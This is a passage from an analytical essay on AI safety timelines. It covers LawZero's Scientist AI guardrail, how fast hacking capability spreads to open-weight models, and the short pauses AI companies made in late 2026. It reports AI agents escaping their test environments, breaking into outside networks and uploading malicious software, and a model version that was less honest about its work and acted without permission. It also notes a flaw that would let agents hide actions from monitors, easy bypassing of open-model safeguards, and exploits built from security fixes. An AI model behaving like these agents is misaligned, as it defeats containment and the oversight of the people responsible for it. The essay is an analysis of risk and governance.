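| 2 years | 6 months | October 2028 | 9 months late | 3 months early |
| 1 year | 2 years | April 2029 | 15 months late | 3 months late |
| 2 years | 2 years | April 2030 | 27 months late | 15 months late |

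This is much better than the hypothetical guaranteed-safe project, which would not be working until 2032 on the same forecast. But it is generous to LawZero, because Bengio estimated a year or two for engineering and a stronger demonstration, and did not promise a finished guardrail in that time.

Wiblin told Bengio that critics think frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answered in part that the design can keep almost all the techniques and data that companies use for models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and that LawZero can build it in stages. The main changes are the format of the data and the training objective. If he is right, the safety tax would be low, since training would cost no more than usual and the resulting model might even be more capable.

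That answer is strong for the methods but weaker for the models. The cheapest way to build a guardrail quickly would be to train an existing language model further as a predictor. But the safety argument starts from a network with random settings, because such a network has no goals. A model that has already learned to imitate people may have some. Someone would then have to show that dangerous predictors are rare among those trained from such a model, which is a different and probably harder claim. LawZero may therefore have to choose between a guardrail that is ready soon and one that the theorem covers.

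Preparing the training data raises the same problem. People cannot sort an internet's worth of text into facts and claims by hand, and if ordinary language models do it, their mistakes and any deceptions go into the data. Bengio's most urgent request to AI companies is not to use untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI. Having a language model label old newspaper articles is a mild case of this, and people can check samples of the labels. Still, LawZero's competitors are using AI throughout their research, and LawZero will have to do without some of that help if it follows its founder's advice strictly.

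Money limits how capable the guardrail can be. Even if a frontier-scale model costs only $2 billion, a low reading of "billions", LawZero's philanthropic and government funding would cover about an eighth of it. If the computation needed to reach a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, LawZero could afford to train a model as capable as today's frontier models in just under two years, provided that it spent everything on training and the price of computing stayed the same. But frontier models would also have improved by then, with METR's time horizons growing about a hundredfold in two years at the recent rate.

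A guardrail does not have to be as capable as the AI it monitors. Even a modest model can detect that an agent has no good reason to delete its activity logs. But it could easily miss a weakness that a stronger AI had hidden in a large program, and the actions that worry people most are likely to be hard to detect in this way. A smaller, cheaper guardrail will be ready sooner, but frontier models will also become too capable for it to monitor sooner.

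A leading company could solve the money problem by training Scientist AI itself. Bengio said that companies could afford this, but that fierce competition kept them too occupied with small improvements to their current methods. He also admitted that he had not yet published the mathematics, though it has since been published. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might be more willing to bet on a different design, and Bengio thought this plausible. Such a company would have the money but would start some way behind the frontier.

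Bengio also considers even a 1% chance that everyone dies unacceptable, and thinks it would be irrational to reject a promising approach just because it might fail or come late. He thinks it foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. These are good reasons to fund LawZero alongside other work, but they have no bearing on how soon the guardrail will be ready.

### Developers who decline the guardrail

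If LawZero finished a good guardrail in 2027 and every leading company installed it, each company's AI would be less likely to do harm of its own accord. But a criminal running an openly available model would leave the guardrail out, and so would a government that found it inconvenient. The guardrail would not end the acute risk period by itself, because it protects people only from the AI systems it monitors and cannot find the others.

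The predictor could also add to the danger if it spread. An AI that can tell whether a recipe for a toxin will work is useful to a poisoner once somebody removes the check on its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access will have to be restricted and regulated. They hope a public version could be safe if it answered only factual questions and refused to predict what particular people would do, since "what would an expert chemist do in my position?" is a way of asking for instructions. Anyone who stole the parameters could ignore these rules, so LawZero would have to guard its safe AI about as carefully as companies should guard their dangerous ones.

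Bengio accepts that technical safety is not enough, because someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell an AI to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the latter.

He proposes a coalition of countries, perhaps only democracies at first and ideally the whole world. In the simplest version of the treaty, members would agree to develop advanced AI only by safe methods, whether Scientist AI or anything else with strong assurances, and not to use it to dominate other countries economically, politically or militarily. They would also share the benefits, because he thinks the arrangement would be unstable otherwise. Many countries would share control of the strongest AI, instead of one or two companies or governments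 holding it.

If countries believed the promises about domination and sharing, they would have less to lose from coming second. As in Dalrymple's game, they would then need less trust in their rivals before building safely.

Bengio's outline doesn't include inspectors, and Scientist AI would be hard to inspect. A country could show that its AI behaves well, but that is weak evidence of how the AI was trained, which is what the safety argument depends on. Inspectors would therefore need to see the training code and data, which companies and armies are least willing to show. Ammann hopes that rivals could check each other's certificates without learning any secrets, but that would be hard to apply to Scientist AI because nobody yet knows how to write such a certificate for consequence invariance.

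The outline also does not say what the coalition would do about countries that stay out. One of them could build the dangerous system if left alone, but if the coalition used its own AI to stop them, they might reasonably call that domination. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting the project. A coalition of democracies could perhaps do the same, but it would first have to decide how these measures fit with its promise.

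The more immediate difficulty is getting the necessary countries to join a treaty. Most of the leading developers are American, and Bengio told AFP in September 2026 that American companies in particular must comply with any future restrictions. That same week, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Canada and Germany, the two governments funding Scientist AI, could sign a treaty much sooner, but it would not cover most frontier development. Bengio also said that society needs time to set up institutions and treaties. Unless somebody slows frontier development, this has to happen in the same two or three years in which LawZero hopes to finish the guardrail.

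## 2025 to 2026: how fast dangerous capabilities spread

LawZero's guardrail seemed like it might be ready before dangerous AI was widespread, but only if a dangerous capability takes a year to spread from its first developer to everyone else. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the delay at less than a year. They compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

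### How far open models trail

On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind publicly available closed models. It counts the days since a closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the parameters on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because nobody has released a better open model.

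Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the leading closed model by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and counted back to the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. This test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the gap was six months.

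Hacking ability may spread at a different speed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually need a specialist with ten years' experience. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

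Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. AISI cautioned that its July result did not show whether open models would make the same leap, but they soon did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open model matched the closed one on three new simulated networks, five months after the closed model's June release. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. Barry's October estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is slightly longer.

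Progress is uneven across skills. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when it came out. But in a test by the American standards agency NIST, it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2 was relatively stronger at hacking. CAISI (2026), the agency's AI testing centre, found it level with a four-month-old model on hacking and a six-month-old one overall.

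The true lag is probably somewhat longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to pass. All these estimates also start counting from public release, so they leave out the time that companies have stronger models before releasing them.

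### Cheaper copies on smaller machines

Once a capable open model exists, an attacker has to pay only to run it, not to train it. AISI compared running costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later with similar ability on the short tasks, cost $0.28, a 45-fold fall. GLM-5.2 was only about two and a half times cheaper than its closed counterpart. These are advertised prices, which include different profit margins, so they are a poor guide to how fast the underlying cost is falling.

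Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025) reports that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. That finding concerns general ability, but if it also held for hacking, a home computer could do by spring 2027 what Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

There is already some sign that dangerous capabilities are spreading. In *A year to fix security*, jyn claims that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, this smaller version of Z.ai's next model has 320 billion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 160 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary graphics card but can fit on an expensive workstation.

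### How a capability gets out

Other developers may develop the same capabilities independently. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On one benchmark for finding known flaws, it beat the leading American models that Z.ai compared it with. An American company cannot prevent rediscovery by guarding its own model, and if it announces a breakthrough, competitors learn that the goal is worth pursuing.

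A quicker route is *distillation*, in which a developer collects another model's answers and trains its own model on them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from two American models. Z.ai did not comment. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 the same way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's uneven results, since answers about general knowledge and programming would teach it little about breaking into networks.

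In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that distilled models do not reproduce the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.1, as a counterexample. A developer can distill a model and then train it further through practice, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which abilities came from which method.

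A competitor who reads about a new training technique can skip the failed experiments behind it, but still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model. Stealing a model's parameters removes the need to train one. Theft could also make the lag shorter than any of the published estimates, because a thief might take a model that its developer hasn't released.

### What might lengthen the lag

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The defenders' head start ended less than five months after the Mythos announcement, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself. Withholding a model makes distillation harder but does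 little to slow a developer with its own training programme. Glasswing is therefore stronger evidence that defenders can use the time before a capability spreads than that anyone can extend that time.

Z.ai also withheld GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for this rule. Developers cannot enforce such a rule on open models once people have downloaded them, and these models' built-in safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but it does not so far cover open ones,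 according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The effect of chip controls is harder to judge. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet the best Chinese open model is three months behind the frontier, while the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is six months behind. China's roughly sevenfold disadvantage in computing power has evidently not produced a lag of years. But the lag might have been even shorter without the controls, and Kratsios alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips that the controls cover.

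Controls may do more to limit how many copies of a model attackers can run. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, argues that defenders could win many contests if they had much more computing power than attackers and used it wisely.

Better security is the obvious defense against theft, and it would matter most for a model dangerous enough to keep secret, but it wouldn't stop others from rediscovering the same capabilities. The effect of security on the lag is almost impossible to measure because failed thefts rarely become public.

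### Attack and defence in 2026

The developers of the Firefox browser were among the first defenders to benefit from AI. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that until then, neither the software industry nor its attackers had largely gained the upper hand. Nobody thought companies could realistically remove every usable flaw, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for anyone without an almost unlimited budget. Mozilla now believes that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement to two changes over a few months: more capable models, and better ways of steering them, running them at scale and filtering out the noise.

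Elsewhere the discoveries put defenders under pressure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) pointed to an exponential rise in vulnerabilities and expected it to take a long time to level off. Critical flaws came to light so quickly in October that people began to speak of "Black October". They included PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform where developers keep their code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs.

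It is harder to tell how much damage attackers did. By the end of October, the disruption had mostly affected people who run large digital services, though Lambert warned that this could change. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a major security incident that week, but Lambert considers the industry a poor guide to new harm because hackers were robbing its companies long before AI could help them.

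A count of vulnerabilities is weak evidence either way, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. If attackers use a constant share of recorded flaws, such as one in a hundred (an invented figure), they use twice as many when the number recorded doubles, even though the average flaw is no more dangerous. But if defenders find and repair most of the new flaws first, the share falls, and the total harm may not rise.

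### The time between a fix and its installation

A published security fix also helps attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows them where the flaw was. Until recently, few people had the skill to turn that knowledge into a working attack before users received the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open model could do it. They gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users, and up to 48 hours to build working attacks from them.

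The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Its attacks could steal files from a user who only visited the attacker's web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers had spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox experiments. To attack the most recent versions, the model had to combine a flaw revealed by the published fixes with an unpublished one. Mozilla has since fixed the unpublished flaw, which should make such attacks harder. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser cost about the same in total and failed.

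Closed models can turn software fixes into attacks even when the source code is secret. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, and the model built complete attacks from eight of them.

Suppose a user installs a fix D days after its publication, and an attacker needs A days to turn it into an attack. The user is then exposed for

max(0, D − A) days.

If attackers used to need 30 days (an invented figure) after an update's release to exploit the flaw it fixed, a user who updated within a week was safe, and a hospital that took 60 days was exposed for 30. If attackers need only two days, the user is exposed for five days and the hospital for 58. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even this may be too slow.

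Not everyone can install fixes faster. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, largely to protect people who are slow to update. Many hospitals and city governments have no full-time security staff. The essay on 2030 predicts that AI agents will take over much of the security work, which would shorten D, but somebody still has to install the agents. A formally verified replacement for a whole program faces at least the same delay, and probably a longer one, because administrators must check that it works with everything else they run.

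### Whether spread is the main danger

In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been freely available from April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month, with little public evidence of disaster. After October's run of critical flaws, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous. Lambert now expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works, but still thinks people will cope.

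Others reply that the damage will come from criminals gradually adopting the models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes a criminal economy in which one person could manage a team of hacking agents. If the agents run on private machines, no company can see what they do or cut them off. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that nobody can keep such abilities from malicious users any longer.

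Open models also help defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of open release whom The Next Web also quotes, answers that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The evidence from 2026 supports Lambert's view of how bad the first few months would be and Papadatos's view of how slowly defences reach the people who need them.

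Software is also an unusually favourable case for defenders, because developers can copy a fix to millions of machines. According to the essay on 2030, AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but this is less certain for biological weapons. For those weapons, the essay presents restrictions on what models will answer as a way to gain time for better detection and vaccines.

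This evidence all concerns people using AI as a tool, so it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry that the first dangerous system may already be fatal. The essay on 2030 describes a takeover as possible but less likely than other bad outcomes, on the grounds that today's models fail in ways related to their assigned task, such as cheating at it, and do not secretly pursue something else. It also warns that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted parties could give them too much power, which makes some spread desirable.

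Much of the disagreement comes down to a single probability. Let q be the chance that a developer of dangerous AI loses control of it, and suppose that n developers each run this risk independently. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 90%, the first developer accounts for nearly all the danger, so limiting the number of developers achieves little. If q is 2%, one developer poses a fairly small risk, but 35 of them bring the total to about 50%. People who think alignment is very hard therefore want to stop the first system, while those who think careful developers will usually succeed have more reason to worry about spread.

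### The measured lag in the timing condition

The table replaces the one-year lag with the measured lags. As before, the first dangerous system appears at the start of 2028 and the hypothetical guaranteed-safe project is working by mid-2032. The last column is for LawZero's guardrail, which would be in use from October 2028 if engineering takes two years and deployment takes six months.

| Lag | Dangerous AI widespread | Delay the guaranteed-safe project needs | Guardrail |
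|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, December 2026) | April 2028 | 4 years 3 months | 6 months late |
| 5 months (AISI, December 2026) | June 2028 | 4 years 1 month | 4 months late |
| 7 months (top of AISI's July range) | August 2028 | 3 years 11 months | 2 months late |
| 10 months (top of the range on private benchmarks) | November 2028 | 3 years 8 months | 1 month early |
| 12 months (earlier assumption) | January 2029 | 3 years 6 months | 3 months early |

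The lag hardly matters for the guaranteed-safe project, because the shortest and longest lags differ by only nine months and the project is years late in every row. It does determine whether the guardrail arrives in time. Under the strict condition, the first dangerous system is already fatal, so the lag does not count. The project then needs four and a half years of delay, and the guardrail is nine months late.

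The time a developer keeps a dangerous model to itself adds to these lags. If the company held the model back for three months and nobody stole it, the lag in the five-month row would become eight months, and the guardrail would be one month late instead of four.

The lag could also grow as AI speeds up AI research, because leading companies use their newest models on their own research before anyone else can. At the recent rate of progress, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a five-month lag already means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best open models can. That gives defenders with early access a considerable advantage in finding and repairing flaws, but hospitals, for example, would not install the repairs any sooner.

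## August to December 2026: the delays that were tried

Under the short forecast, LawZero's guardrail needs a deliberate delay of about six months, and the hypothetical guaranteed-safe project needs one of around four years. In the second half of 2026, AI companies slowed down for days or weeks at a time after some of their own AI agents escaped from the environments meant to contain them.

### Agents that got out

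The most serious known case came in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had weakened their safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research network and into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

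OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the alarm to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but those on duty decided the test could continue.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests and found three escapes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. An outside evaluator had misconfigured the test network, and Claude models reached real servers and uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security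 overhaul* (2026).

None of these agents came close to causing a catastrophe, but in each case a developer failed to contain its own AI. That kind of failure makes the lag useless to people who fear the first dangerous system.

### The summer pause

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the two weeks had ended. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

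OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the promise is voluntary, although European law requires frontier companies to have some policy of this kind.

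In practice the halt was partial and short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company delayed parts of Astra's development, concluded that the model did reach the critical level, and released it on 3 September. That was 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first time a frontier company had publicly slowed a model because of what it could do to computer networks.

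OpenAI's own conditions for resuming required stronger isolation of anything that runs code written by a model, and new monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions. Staff chose not to pause after the June alarm, but they are now supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within half an hour that a top-priority alarm is false.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is a rare measurement of part of the safety tax. It leaves out the engineering work and lost time, which OpenAI also described as very costly.

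It is unclear what the two-week pause achieved for alignment. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong, adding tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of trials when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running lines of alignment research, so most of the improvement probably did not depend on the pause.

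The pause favoured safety work a little. Many research jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent that had been assigned to gather information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside its environment. The company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the alarm three minutes later.

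On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models, evaluating them, and using them internally with tools. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as normal.

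OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their own environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The pause lasted eleven days counting from the escape, or six from the announcement. OpenAI did not restart the run in which the escape happened, and planned a new one with more alignment training.

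During this exercise the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without realising it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so users were still exposed about seven months later.

Outsiders could not confirm that OpenAI had met its own conditions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs when Reuters reported their findings in October.

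Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for the future. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants, but OpenAI called that an aspiration. Even a safety case would be much weaker than the guarantee Dalrymple wanted, because it doesn't have to include a formal world model or a proof.

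### The model that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI was also preparing GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had released at the start of September, but decided on 28 September not to release it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision as a delay, while *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI had abandoned the release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models.

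OpenAI's own researchers had warned about the new version. It was better at finishing long tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model so far. Good behaviour in one version evidently did not carry over to the next, so a developer may have to repeat much of the work for each version.

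Zeff's account of OpenAI's plans soon proved correct. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, and the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks for a successor.

Withdrawing a release also differs from pausing training. The developer can still use the model in its own research, so F, the date of the first dangerous system, may not move. Withdrawal does change how soon others can copy the model's answers or use the model for harm, which may lengthen the lag.

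### Speeches, an appeal and a declaration

In September the heads of the leading companies were also asking for a general slowdown. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Later that month Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council.

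*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* called for licences and liability insurance, as in medicine and aviation. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to release. Companies say they would slow down if they could. Bengio replied that they can, but that nobody should count on them to do so.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, though the United States and China can each veto them. The speeches imposed no obligations. Bengio later cited a discouraging precedent, the 1946 US offer to place the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would leave the arms race first.

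On 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed the companies' employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that the companies' safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that safety work sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect governments to regulate in time either. He wrote that LawZero had government funding and a plan to raise billions, but that it and similar groups lacked "time, and people like you."

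This appeal could help the safe side more directly than any of the pauses. Sixty experienced recruits would meet LawZero's hiring target for the year and shorten the build time. The frontier companies employ thousands of people, so losing sixty would hardly slow them.

There is a strong argument against leaving, however. GPT-6.1 Astra stayed off the market because researchers inside OpenAI objected to it. If those who care most about safety go, the remaining staff may be less likely to object next time. Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described colleagues as resigned to the race and trying only to do their own part safely. How much an insider can achieve probably depends on the job, so someone who can stop a release has more reason to stay than someone who makes a small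 improvement to a model that will come out anyway.

Governments moved more slowly. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but the text has no deadlines and no common limit on risk. It also does not require signatories to stop training AI models.

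On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. If they met this deadline exactly, they would finish the framework five weeks before the date the short forecast gives for the first dangerous system, and governments would still have to put it into force.

### What keeps companies from stopping together

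A company can decide alone to pause its training, but agreeing with competitors to pause is legally risky in the United States because antitrust law may prohibit rivals from jointly holding back their products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work could proceed without one.

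Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share information about escapes, but it seems less likely to reassure them about an agreement to stop training for a year.

The legal risk matters because companies that can't discuss a pause have little basis for predicting what their rivals will do. In Dalrymple's game, each player builds safely only if it expects the other to do the same.

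OpenAI and Anthropic did not agree that a pause was necessary. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need one if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a long pause could have been expensive for whichever stopped first. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic did pause some non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, but gives no dates.

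Companies may have a financial incentive to pause training briefly. In September OpenAI had so little spare computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers, so a few weeks without training may cost less than the company's rivals would assume.

Competition with China is the other common reason for not stopping. Bengio describes the argument as a belief that China must not be first to build AI that improves itself, and rejects it because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. The argument is also weaker for short pauses than for long ones. The best Chinese open model was about three months behind, so every American company could have stopped for a month and still been ahead when it resumed. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level in November, so either would have lost its position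 within days if it had stopped alone. The main obstacle to a pause of a few weeks is therefore the rivalry between American companies, which is also where antitrust law applies, and China becomes the main obstacle once a pause lasts longer than about three months.

OpenAI says it will press for international standards on when AI development should slow or stop. In its paper on cyber defence, it promised detailed proposals for "pacing the frontier" that would combine joint action by the companies with government monitoring and incentives. That combination could address both obstacles, since governments can authorise a joint pause at home and negotiate one abroad.

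Some nonprofits have sought a halt through the courts. On 12 November Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They are asking the court to use California's laws on unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. The companies also face a separate suit alleging that they agreed to slow down.

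The November suit is the only measure from these months that could halt several leading developers at once for a long time. The nonprofits would first have to win the case, and probably the appeals, and a court order would not bind Chinese developers. An order might also stop useful work. LawZero is in Montreal and is not a defendant, but anyone who needs better American models to help with their work would have to wait for them.

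### Days against years

The table lists what each measure achieved by early December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it bound | Delay to frontier AI | Effect on safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer pause | OpenAI, by its own choice | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Some delay, but safety jobs restarted first |
| Slowdown of Astra | OpenAI, under its own policy | At most 27 days to release | Stronger safeguards on one model |
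| September pause | OpenAI, by its own choice | 11 days | Also stopped safety research that used the newest models with tools |
| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, by its own choice | At most about seven weeks to release, perhaps none to training | Little |
| Security Council speeches | Nobody | None | None |
| Bengio's appeal | Nobody | Negligible | Possibly more staff for LawZero |
| Paris Call | Signatories, by promise only | None | None so far |
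| Guterres's request | Nobody | None | None |
| Antitrust suit | Nobody yet | None, and may discourage a joint pause | None directly |
| Suit seeking a halt | Nobody yet | None | None |

The two training pauses add up to 25 days. A more generous count would include the whole time that OpenAI's largest run was on hold. If the hold began as early as 1 July, it lasted 58 days, and the total is 69 days, or about ten weeks. OpenAI continued smaller experiments during the hold, so its research probably lost less time than this.

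Twenty-five days is less than 2% of the four years that the guaranteed-safe project needs, and 69 days is less than 5%. *AI 2040* calls for ten years of delay and *A Narrow Path* for twenty. The proposal closest to these short delays is Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a leading company uses up a lead of one to twelve months. But under Plan C the company waits to pause until AI can take over most of the safety research, while OpenAI used its time mainly to repair its security.

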